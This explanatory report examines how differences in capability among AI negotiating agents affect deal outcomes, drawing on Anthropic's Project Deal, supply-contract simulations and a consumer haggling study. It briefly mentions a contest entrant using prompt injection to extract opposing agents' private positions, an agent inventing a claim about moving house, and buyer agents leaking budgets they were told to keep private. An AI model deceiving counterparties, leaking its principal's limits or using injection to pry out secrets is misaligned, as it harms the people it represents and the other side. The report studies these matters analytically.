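# Unequal AI negotiators: how differences in capability affect who gets the better deal, and what could protect the weaker side

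## What AI delegates negotiate over and how the result is measured

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers some or all of the offers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this in ordinary prose. They can read a listing, argue about the condition of the goods, make a counteroffer, and accept or walk away. The person or firm an AI agent negotiates for is its *principal*. An agent authorized to close a deal without further approval is a *delegate*, and the other side is the *counterparty*. Some models negotiate better than others, so the principal with the weaker delegate may get a worse deal.

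In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' belongings in several parallel runs of the same office market. In one run, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, sold an employee's broken folding bicycle for $38. In another, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, sold it for the same owner to the same buyer for $65. A single pair of sales cannot separate the effect of the model from luck, because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next. The two prices also don't show how good either deal was, which depends on the least the owner would have accepted and the most the buyer would have paid.

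### Dividing the surplus

Suppose that the owner of a bicycle would accept $40 rather than keep it, and that a buyer would pay up to $80. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would take rather than walk away. The difference of $40 is the *surplus*, the gain that the deal creates and that both lose if they fail to agree. Write *s* for the seller's reservation price, *b* for the buyer's and *p* for the price they settle on. The fraction of the surplus that the buyer obtains, the buyer's *surplus share*, is then

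(*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*),

and the seller has the rest. At $55 the buyer has 62.5% of the surplus. At $65 the buyer has only 37.5%. The table shows what the same $10 looks like in other measures, if the owner had listed the bicycle at $100.

| Measure | Deal at $55 | Deal at $65 | Effect of the extra $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | $25 | $15 | down 40% |
| Seller's gain | $15 | $25 | up 67% |
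| Buyer's surplus share | 62.5% | 37.5% | down 25 points |
| Price reduction rate | 45% | 35% | down 10 points |

The *price reduction rate* is the discount as a percentage of the listed price. Researchers can compute it from the listed price and the sale price, both of which are observable. Computing the surplus share requires both reservation prices, which real people seldom reveal and may not know. A given change in one measure also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the other. Suppose a more expensive bicycle is listed at $1,000, its owner would accept $940, and the buyer would pay $980. If the sale price rises from $955 to $965, the price reduction rate falls by only one percentage point, but the buyer's share of the surplus still falls by 25 points.

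The main experiments use different measures. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over consumer goods and reported price reduction rates. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated supply contracts and reported the buyer's share of the surplus. Anthropic reported dollars per item. A smaller figure in the consumer simulation than in the supply contracts therefore does not show that the choice of agent matters less to consumers.

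Even percentages from the same experiment can mislead when they have different denominators. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a plain-language summary of the consumer simulation, reports that a weaker agent costs buyers around 2% and sellers up to 14%. The buyers' figure is a percentage of the price and the sellers' is a percentage of profit, which is a much smaller sum, so the figures do not show that a weak agent hurts sellers seven times as much as buyers. In the bicycle example, a fall from $65 to $55 cuts the price by 15% and the seller's gain by 40%.

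Reservation prices depend on *outside options*, what each party can get if the talks fail. If the buyer finds an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $60, she will no longer pay $80 for this one. Two delegates who split the surplus evenly would then agree on $50 instead of $60, so the buyer saves $10 without any improvement in her agent. Liang and Xu set both outside options to zero, so each side gets nothing if the talks fail. This separates bargaining from the question of whose threat to leave is credible. It also removes an advantage that no model can supply, such as that of a firm with ten possible suppliers, which can refuse an offer more easily than a supplier with one customer.

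Averages over completed deals leave out negotiations that end without a deal. A seller's delegate that insists on $75 and gets it half the time has a higher average selling price than one that always settles at $65, but it earns less per negotiation, averaging $17.50 rather than $25. For this reason Zhu and colleagues reported how often each seller closed a deal as well as how much it earned. A side's share of the surplus can also be negative. If the buyer's delegate agrees to $90, the buyer has made a *loss-making deal*, an agreement worse for her than none, and her share is minus 25%. Liang and Xu excluded such contracts from their main analysis of how the surplus divides and counted them separately. An average share calculated this way covers only deals in which neither side lost money, so an agent whose typical mistake is to accept a bad contract looks better than it is.

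### One term or several

In the consumer simulation, the two agents could bargain only over price. Zhu and colleagues used 100 real products (electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate), had the buyer's agent make the first offer, and allowed up to 30 rounds. They call the game zero-sum because each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller does not receive. That is strictly true only of completed deals, where anything a better agent gains for its principal comes from the other party. If talks break down, both sides can lose.

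A contract with several terms works differently. The agents that Liang and Xu tested negotiated two numbers at once, a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The seller makes the goods for $30 each, and the buyer resells them for $60 each to customers whose demand *D* is uncertain. The seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*. The buyer's expected profit is 60·E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell, given that nobody can sell more than they have ordered or more than customers want. When one adds the two profits, the payment cancels out:

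total surplus = 60·E[min(*D*, *q*)] − 30*q*.

Only the quantity affects the total surplus, which the payment then divides between the two principals. If customers were certain to want exactly 80 units, an order of 80 would create a surplus of $2,400. An order of 60 would create $1,800, and so would an order of 100, because 20 units would go unsold. Two delegates who settled on 60 units would therefore lose their principals a combined $600, whatever payment they agreed on. Economists call the ratio of the surplus achieved to the largest possible surplus *efficiency*, which is 75% for an order of 60.

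A skilled negotiator can therefore gain by winning a larger share of the surplus or by increasing the total, and the surplus share measures only the first. For example, a buyer who gets 45% of a $2,400 surplus receives $1,080, while one who gets half of $1,800 receives only $900. When a negotiation covers several terms, the total surplus should be reported along with each side's share.

### Capability and what is easily mistaken for it

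*Capability* here means how well a model performs across tasks in general. Researchers approximate it by benchmark results, parameter count, or the model's tier in its supplier's range, from cheap baseline to flagship. When one agent gets a better price than another, capability may not explain the whole difference, because three other causes can produce the same result.

*Disposition*, how readily an agent concedes, also affects the result. The clearest evidence comes from *self-play*, a test in which the same model represents both sides, so neither side is more capable. If only capability mattered, buyers should do about equally well whichever company's model was used. Liang and Xu ran nine models from three companies under the same instructions and found that the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen family. The most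 extreme result came from Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max. Its two copies agreed on a nearly ideal quantity and realised almost 99% of the available surplus, but the seller left 91% of the surplus with the buyer.

Matches against other companies' models can show whether Qwen3-Max is a hard buyer or a soft seller, which self-play cannot. As a seller facing the OpenAI and Google flagships, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus on average, which points to softness in the seller's role. Differences in capability may partly explain this result, since efficiency also dropped in those matches, to between 92% and 94%. Liang and Xu do not claim to know the origin of these profiles, which could come from training data, the criteria by which a company rewards a model's answers, or safety tuning. The shares also describe behaviour under one set of prompts, and another set might change them. Still, a firm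 that chose Qwen3-Max as its selling agent based on general ability alone would have kept a small share of the surplus in these matches.

A delegate can also get a better deal because it has better information. If the buyer's delegate in the bicycle example knew that the seller would take $40, it could offer $42 and wait, which takes little skill. Most experiments deliberately give the two sides different information. In the consumer simulation, the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent does not. In the supply contracts, the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A buyer expecting strong sales can therefore pretend to expect weak ones to lower the payment. Because of these differences, comparing buyers with sellers doesn't separate an agent's ability from its information. A fairer test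 changes only the model playing a given role, and Zhu and colleagues made this possible by having each model play both roles against every other model.

An agent's knowledge can be hard to separate from its ability, because a skilled agent may extract information it was not given. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that one entrant in a large negotiation contest run by MIT researchers used prompt injection (planting text that another model will mistake for an instruction) to get opposing agents to disclose their private positions.

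The principal's instructions also affect the result, even when they look like background information. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents budgets ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and told all of them to get the lowest price they could. Agents with larger budgets gave in sooner and won smaller discounts on the same products. This is partly because an agent that obeys a low limit can only agree to a low price. But the early concessions are a hazard for a principal who states a generous limit. Someone with $120 in the bank may value a bicycle at $80. A delegate that treats the $120 as what she is willing to pay will concede money she never meant to offer. In the supply contracts, too, the degree of patience specified in the prompts affected the division of the surplus more than the choice of model did.

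### Where agents already bargain

Most commercial use so far is in procurement, where firms buy from other firms. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, sort the systems by how much a person still decides. In the most cautious kind, software drafts terms and flags risks for a human negotiator. In the middle kind, software adjusts prices within fixed limits while people make the critical decisions, as at the shipping company Maersk, where an expert approves the final agreement. The third kind, the only one that is strictly speaking a delegate, completes deals without human approval. They report that Walmart uses it to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods.

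Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that the retailer has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart therefore gave this work to a chatbot. According to the trade association ASCM, the chatbot negotiates payment, termination and the expansion of business within precise limits, and it has reached deals with 68% of the suppliers that took part, at an average saving of 3%.

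The software comes from Pactum, which specializes in automated procurement. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, a page of customer results online in November 2026, lists more than 50 large companies with $55 billion of spending under management, over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell, and typical cost reductions of 1% to 7%. These are a seller's claims about its own product, and the cost reductions have the same weakness as the price reduction rate. A 3% price cut with nothing in return removes 60% of a supplier's profit if that profit is 5% of the price, but the same cut may be a good trade for a supplier that gets faster payment or a longer contract in exchange.

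Alibaba offers AI agents to smaller businesses. Its Accio Sourcing Toolkit, which Digital Commerce 360 (2026) described in July, contacts many suppliers at once and negotiates around the clock over price, sample costs, production times, minimum orders and shipping. It can also cite one supplier's best terms as leverage in talks with the others. The user must approve the price, the terms and the order before a deal closes. In November 2026 Alibaba.com began to offer small European firms a free package that includes an Accio purchasing agent, according to etailment's *Alibaba.com Accio* (2026). The same article reports a survey by the company and Small Business Britain in which only 5% of small and medium-sized British firms used agentic AI regularly. In City News Service's *Beware of AI in E-Commerce, Alibaba Warns*, Alibaba.com's president says that the best general models completed just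 over 61% of 107 e-commerce tasks without help, and that people should keep decisions on procurement and payment.

AI agents that act for consumers have mostly been able to buy things before they could negotiate prices. Walmart opened its shops to customers' AI assistants in October 2026, and customers can either set a spending limit or approve each purchase. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes searching and paying but no negotiation over price. An exception is FishBargain, a tool mentioned by Liang and Xu that bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. On the business side, the chatbot that Van Hoek and colleagues describe negotiates with human suppliers. None of these accounts describes two agents with full authority bargaining against each other, so the evidence on such encounters comes from experiments.

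## An experiment with real goods: Anthropic's Project Deal

Most of these experiments use invented goods. Project Deal, the office market in which two agents sold the same bicycle for $38 and $65, used employees' own belongings, and the owners handed them over at the end. Anthropic also randomly assigned participants a stronger or a weaker model, which makes it possible to estimate the dollar value of the difference between the models.

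### How the market worked

For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office took part. Each had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) for that person's agent.

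The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's, or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary prose with no fixed protocol. Participants could not step in or approve deals, so the agents had full authority to trade for them. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way outside an experiment.

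The company ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and instructions. In runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants could watch runs A and B on Slack, but they didn't know how the runs differed or which one would be carried out. It was run A, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then exchanged their goods as agreed in those deals.

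The goods and the owners' wishes were real, and participants gave their instructions without knowing which run would count. But everyone had Opus in run A, the only run whose deals were carried out, so no employee actually incurred the losses that Anthropic attributes to Haiku.

### What the stronger model gained

The table gives the main estimates. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

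| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | +2.07 | 0.001 | Runs B and C |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.63 percentage points | 0.057 | 1,150 listings in runs B and C |
| Price when the same item sells under each model | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 44 items |
| Price with Opus as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 782 deals in all four runs |
| Price with Opus as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | 782 deals in all four runs |

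Some people own more desirable things than others, and random assignment among 69 people can by chance give more of them the better model. To account for this, Anthropic used *fixed effects*, which compare each person only with themselves. Suppose Ana completes eight deals with Opus in one run and six with Haiku in the other, while Ben completes three with Opus and one with Haiku. Ana completes more deals than Ben with either model, but each completes two more with Opus than with Haiku, and a regression with person fixed effects estimates that difference of two. People who had the same model in both runs don't affect this estimate. When Anthropic also allowed for any overall difference between runs B and C, the estimate changed only from 2.07 to 2.11.

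Two additional deals per person is a large difference, since the average participant in run A took part in 5.4, counting both purchases and sales. Most of the additional deals were probably purchases. The 1,150 listings come to about eight items per person in each run, so a rise of 6.63 percentage points in the chance of a sale would add only about half a sale per person. That leaves roughly one and a half more purchases, which are harder to count as successes than sales are. At the final exchange, one participant found that his Opus agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and that purchase counts as one of the 186 completed deals.

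The figure is also relative to other people in the same market. If an Opus agent reaches a seller first, a Haiku agent may lose the item it wanted, so the same sale raises the Opus count and lowers the Haiku count. Giving everyone Opus would therefore not necessarily get each person two more deals.

Prices are more direct evidence of bargaining. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap can arise. The Opus agent asked $60, several buyers competed, and the ruby sold for $65. The Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Much of the $30 difference was in place before anyone made an offer, because the asking prices were already $20 apart. The average gain adds up to about $160 over the 44 items, so if the ruby was one of them, it accounts for nearly a fifth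 of the total. An average in dollars also doesn't show whether cheap items gained in proportion to their price.

This comparison ignores who was buying. Anthropic therefore also estimated the effect of both sides' models together, using fixed effects for items instead of people. In simplified form, the regression is

price = item's usual price + run effect + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*,

where *S* is 1 if Opus is selling and 0 if Haiku is, and *B* is the same for the buyer. Take an item that two Haiku agents would trade for $20. The predicted price is $22.68 if only the seller has Opus and $17.55 if only the buyer does. If both have it, the price is $20.23, almost what it was with two weak agents. The all-Opus runs offer no comparison between models, but they provide more sales of each item and so help to establish its usual price. In all, 161 items sold at least twice.

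The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is about an eighth of the mean. In run A, the average participant made 5.4 deals, worth about $116 in total. A person who lost $2.57 on each, the average of the two estimates, would be about $14 worse off. The effect is again larger as a share of the owner's gain than as a share of the price. If an owner would accept as little as $15 for an item that sells for $20, an additional $2.68 raises the price by 13% and the gain by 54%.

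When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is a poor measure of what a buyer loses by having Haiku, because the two averages cover different goods, and Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things from Opus sellers. The regression puts the effect of the buyer's model at only $2.45, but it assigns each side's model a fixed effect whatever the opponent, so it would miss anything extra that a strong seller might gain from a weak buyer.

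Anthropic points to a weakness that also affects the regression. It assigned models to people at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Opus could therefore get higher prices by being better at finding the buyer who wants an item most, even if it haggles no better than Haiku. The person it represents would still benefit, but by less in a market where each seller faces a single buyer. There is little evidence that Opus got high prices by refusing reasonable offers and leaving goods unsold. Its estimated effect on the chance of a sale was positive, though it narrowly missed significance.

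The number of tests is another reason for some caution about the price results. The company reports *p*-values for ten main comparisons, and with ten independent tests there would be a 40% chance of at least one falling below 0.05 by luck. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.005, and only the result for the number of deals meets it. The three price estimates all favour Opus, but they aren't three separate confirmations because they draw on overlapping sets of deals.

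### Whether people with weaker agents noticed

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs and surveyed them. Of the 69 participants, 61 ranked the runs and 52 finished the questionnaire. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so the midpoint, 4, was the fairest possible score. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* misreads these scores of around 4 as a sign that the agents struggled to strike especially good deals.

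The survey is not very good evidence that people with weaker models failed to notice their disadvantage, although Anthropic writes that they did in its summary of the study. A subheading in The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* makes the stronger claim that the losers "had no clue they were losing".

The most direct evidence comes from 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 put their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. Chance alone would often produce a split this uneven (*p* = 0.345). But with so few people, the result would have been significant only if at least 20 had ranked their Opus run higher. Even if 70% of all users preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would detect it only about half the time. The data are compatible with a true share of users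 preferring their Opus results between about 42% and 76%.

Satisfaction with individual deals has the same problem. Participants rated deals by their Opus agents 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale than deals by their Haiku agents, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.378). Working back from that *p*-value gives a plausible range for the true difference of 0.3 points in Haiku's favour to 0.7 points in Opus's. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

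The near-identical fairness scores look more convincing, but the scale could hide a gap. Anthropic describes its two ends only as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties are the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that sells at a high price moves the score towards one end, and one that buys at a low price moves it towards the other. Opus's average score across its deals could then stay at 4 even if every deal were lopsided.

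A person can also notice a bad price and still like the overall result. Participants ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, which contained different things. Someone whose Haiku agent sold a lamp for $3 less but found a book she had long wanted may reasonably prefer the Haiku run. Judgments of fairness don't show whether people noticed a bad price either, because many prices for the same item can be fair. If a seller would take $30 for a bicycle and the buyer would pay $80, both gain at either $38 or $65, and the seller may reasonably call either price fair. To find out whether people had noticed, researchers would have to ask them whether their agent could have got a better price, and by how much.

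Participants saw the outcomes of all four runs, so a person whose bicycle sold for $38 in one and $65 in another could compare the prices, though not trace the difference to the model. Outside an experiment, the owner would see only the $38 and might never read the negotiation. This is a better reason than the survey to expect such losses to go unnoticed, and customers who don't notice them may not put pressure on the suppliers of weak agents. Participants were broadly content with the service, and 46% said they would pay for one like it.

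### What the instructions changed

Participants could tell their agents how to bargain. One asked for hard negotiation and low opening offers, while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read every interview and decide whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared results between the two groups. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.43). They also sold for about $6 more. However, these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for the gap between each seller's asking price and minimum, the difference fell to $0.95 (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not significant (*p* = 0.778).

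Disobedience is unlikely to explain this. One participant, Rowan, asked his agent to speak like an exasperated cowboy who was down on his luck, and it did so in both its listings and its negotiations. In run A, where it ran on Opus, it also stated in its request for a bicycle that it had up to $100 to spend. This probably gave little away, since every participant had the same $100, but if budgets had been private, it could have cost Rowan money. Following an instruction about style is also easier than bargaining hard, which requires an agent to judge when the other side will give way.

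Anthropic concludes that in this experiment the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its evidence on the model's effect is stronger. The company assigned the models at random and could compare the same person under both. It did not assign the instructions, and each person kept the same ones in all four runs, so their effect can be estimated only by comparing different people with different goods. Sellers who want aggressive bargaining may own more valuable things, or may overprice them. Controlling for the asking price can also remove part of the instructions' effect, because telling an agent to start high is itself a bargaining instruction.

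The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Judging by its *p*-value, aggressive instructions could plausibly have saved a buyer up to about $3.30 per item or cost the buyer up to $4.50. They could therefore have helped buyers as much as using Opus, which saved an estimated $2.45 per item. Anthropic notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, instructions about patience mattered more than the choice of model, but those instructions were more precise than a request to be aggressive.

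Anthropic has since run a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and Claude agents traded on their behalf after chatting with each person for about five minutes. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. People who ask for aggression may differ from those who don't, so changing the instructions directly makes for a fairer test of their effect. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The experiment comes from the same company as Project Deal and, because participants exchanged books, does not retest that project's dollar amounts.

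*Project Swap* also measured how well the agents knew what their principals wanted. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. This means that a better negotiator could correct only some of the mistakes in Project Deal. The interviews there were also short and often yielded little detail, and an agent more skilled at haggling would still not have known that its principal already had a snowboard.

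### How far the result extends

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, traded with colleagues, and began with $100 of the company's money. They may be better than most people at instructing Claude. They also had reasons to be gentle with each other, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A firm that designs its agent to extract as much as possible from strangers might produce a wider gap than this experiment did. But with more money at stake, people might set firmer price limits or insist on approving each deal, and so lose less. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

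False statements by agents could also do more harm in a commercial market. In run A, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one of the agents blamed a delay on being busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person online. Nobody lost anything as a result. In a sale, an invented story about another buyer or an urgent deadline could change the price, and a model that told such stories more convincingly would look like a better negotiator in the data.

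Anthropic was also studying its own products, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its top model earns users more money. However, it published the results that were not statistically significant and the agents' more embarrassing purchases, and it gave exact *p*-values for its main tests.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both come from Anthropic, so they are likely to be more alike in disposition than models from rival companies, which makes capability a more plausible explanation of the difference here. But their dispositions may still differ somewhat, and the experiment had no market in which Haiku represented everyone, which would have served as a self-play test. Results from one pair of models also cannot establish whether the price advantage grows steadily with capability or appears only when one side falls below some minimum level of competence.

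## Simulated consumer sales and the mistakes that cost weaker agents money

The consumer simulation by Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, from GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, to o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. This is a much wider range of ability than in Project Deal, which compared only two models. The researchers also examined the negotiations for the errors behind the bad deals, which offers evidence on whether weaker agents lose because they haggle less skilfully or because they make plain mistakes.

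### How the simulation worked

The researchers drew 50 of their 100 products at random. Each model sold to and bought from every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets for each product. This made 250 negotiations for each of 81 pairings, or just over 20,000 in all. Besides GPT-3.5 and o3, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

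Both agents knew the listed price, but the seller's agent didn't know the buyer's budget. The dataset includes a Toyota Camry with a listed price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596. The table shows what the five budgets would be for this car.

| Budget level | Rule | Budget for the Camry | Budget minus wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × listed price | $32,394 | $10,798 |
| Retail | listed price | $26,995 | $5,399 |
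| Mid | halfway between listed price and cost | $24,296 | $2,700 |
| Wholesale | wholesale cost | $21,596 | $0 |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale cost | $17,277 | −$4,319 |

At the two lowest budgets, no deal can leave both sides better off, so a good agent should walk away. Two-fifths of the negotiations therefore test whether an agent can refuse a deal, and the rest test how well it divides a surplus.

The main measure is the price reduction rate, which for a listed price *L* and an agreed price *p* is

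price reduction rate = 100 × (*L* − *p*) / *L*.

A high average rate means that a model buys well when it is the buyer and sells badly when it is the seller.

Another model, GPT-4o, tracked each negotiation by extracting the seller's latest price and judging whether the buyer had accepted, refused or wanted to continue. If it misread a message, the results would include a good or bad deal that the agents never made. GPT-4o also estimated the wholesale costs, since firms rarely publish them. Any errors in these estimates matter less for comparing models, because every seller of a product worked from the same figure.

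### What a weaker model cost

Zhu and colleagues measured the financial cost of the capability gap by comparing negotiations between a strong and a weak model with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides. They treated R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Price reduction rate | Average payment | Change from baseline |
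|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

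Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weak sellers received about 7% to 14% less. The last column is calculated from the payments and differs slightly from the published percentages. For example, the published overpayment is 2.09% for both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, although their average payments differ by almost $2,000. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions.

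A more serious problem is that expensive homes dominate the average payments. With 39 deals in the comparison, 10% off the Camry would lower the average by only $69, while 10% off a $5 million house would lower it by nearly $13,000. Averages of the price reduction rate weight each product equally and describe ordinary purchases better. By that measure, a buyer with GPT-3.5 paid 97.0% of the listed price instead of 93.9%, which is 3.3% more. A seller with GPT-3.5 received 82.7% instead of 93.9%, which is 12% less. Sellers still lose more than buyers, but the gap is smaller than in the average payments.

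Zhu and colleagues calculated the sellers' loss from payments, although they and Stanford HAI's summary of the study describe it as lost profit. The buyers' 2% and the sellers' 14% are therefore both percentages of the price, and profit would have fallen much further. At the baseline discount of 6.11%, the Camry sells for about $25,350 and earns its seller $3,750 above the wholesale cost. At the 17.35% discount that GPT-3.5 conceded, it sells for about $22,310 and earns $715. This 12% drop in price cuts the profit by 81%.

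The 39 deals are also a selected group. Zhu and colleagues kept only cases in which all seven pairings reached an agreement, so that they could compare the pairings on the same cases. If a case is one product at one budget, they kept 39 of 250. The excluded cases are probably the harder ones. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much money is lost when a weak agent misses good deals or a strong one holds out too long.

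Across the full set of models, the choice of seller affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers. GPT-3.5 may have conceded so much to every buyer that a better one had little left to gain. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average discounts that each model obtained across all sellers were also close together.

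The small difference between buyers also makes it doubtful that strong agents were outwitting GPT-3.5. If a seller gives similar discounts to good and bad bargainers, most of its loss comes from its own behaviour. *TERMS Bench*, a newer negotiation benchmark, argues that when two language models negotiate, the final result doesn't show which one made the mistake. It therefore replaces one side with a simulated counterparty whose preferences and strategy the evaluator knows, so that a bad result can be traced to a particular error by the agent being tested.

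### Whether the losses shrink steadily as models improve

R1, GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models come from three companies, so their results may reflect differences in disposition as well as capability. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by testing six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The six models negotiated with each other as both buyers and sellers, and each also negotiated with R1. In both tests, the larger models tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and higher prices as sellers.

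As in Project Deal, comparing models from one family makes it more plausible that capability caused the differences in results. But the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, may struggle to follow a negotiation at all, so improvement from there doesn't show that a good model gains much by becoming excellent. Against R1, moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 14-billion-parameter version cut the buyer's overpayment from 2.2% to 1.1%, but the seller's shortfall only from 7.6% to 6.9%.

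The researchers also combined each model's discounts as a buyer, its resistance to discounts as a seller and its total profit into one negotiation score, which they compared with published benchmarks. The score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), 0.87 with a mathematics test and 0.80 with a science test. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line. The correlation with parameter count was only 0.53, partly because GPT-3.5 is large but old and some suppliers don't publish the size of their models. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models, but general ability was a reasonable guide to bargaining success in this simulation.

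By far the largest gain in sellers' total profit came from replacing GPT-3.5 with an ordinary competent model. Across the same products, most models earned roughly 9.6 times as much as GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much and DeepSeek-R1 12 times. The ratios are so large because GPT-3.5 earned so little. On the Camry, a seller at the baseline discount makes five times the profit of one that gives away 17.35%. GPT-4.1 still earned nearly 40% more than the ordinary models, so a stronger agent can have an advantage even over sellers that avoid disastrous bargaining.

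In completed sales, o3 held its prices better than any other seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level and did not earn the most. GPT-4.1 and R1 adjusted better to what each buyer could pay. The Qwen models and GPT-3.5 closed many sales but made little profit on each.

All nine models are now old, and the two that caused the largest losses, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, are far less capable than cheap current models. The percentages above are therefore not reliable estimates of what a consumer would lose with a weak agent today. The researchers also avoided tuning their prompts, to observe how the models behave without much guidance, so a carefully designed product might have done better even then. Their broader concern does not depend on these particular models, because a shopper might still use a small model on a phone against a merchant's large model in a data centre.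 *AgenticPay*, a 2026 benchmark for buyers and sellers with private limits, also reports substantial gaps in negotiation performance among newer leading models.

### How agents lose the money

Suppose a laptop is listed at $1,000 and the buyer has told her delegate it may spend up to $1,200. Her delegate asks whether the price is negotiable, and the seller's delegate responds by asking for the buyer's budget. The buyer's delegate answers that it can go up to $1,200. The seller's delegate then offers the laptop for $1,150 with shipping today, and the buyer's delegate accepts because this is within its budget. The buyer pays $150 more than she would have without negotiating.

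This exchange is invented, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in their transcripts. Sellers asked about the budget early, and many buyers' agents readily revealed it. The sellers based their offers on that number even when it exceeded the listed price, and the buyers accepted without objecting. Buyers overpaid mainly at the high budget. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models all overpaid in some of these deals, while the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's three newest models did not.

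Zhu and colleagues regard this as disobedience, because they had instructed buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. But the paper has two versions of the buyer's prompt, and only the shorter one includes that instruction. The longer one has only an instruction to keep internal thoughts and strategy private. If the agents received the longer version, their weakness was failing to infer that a spending limit is part of a strategy, rather than ignoring a rule.

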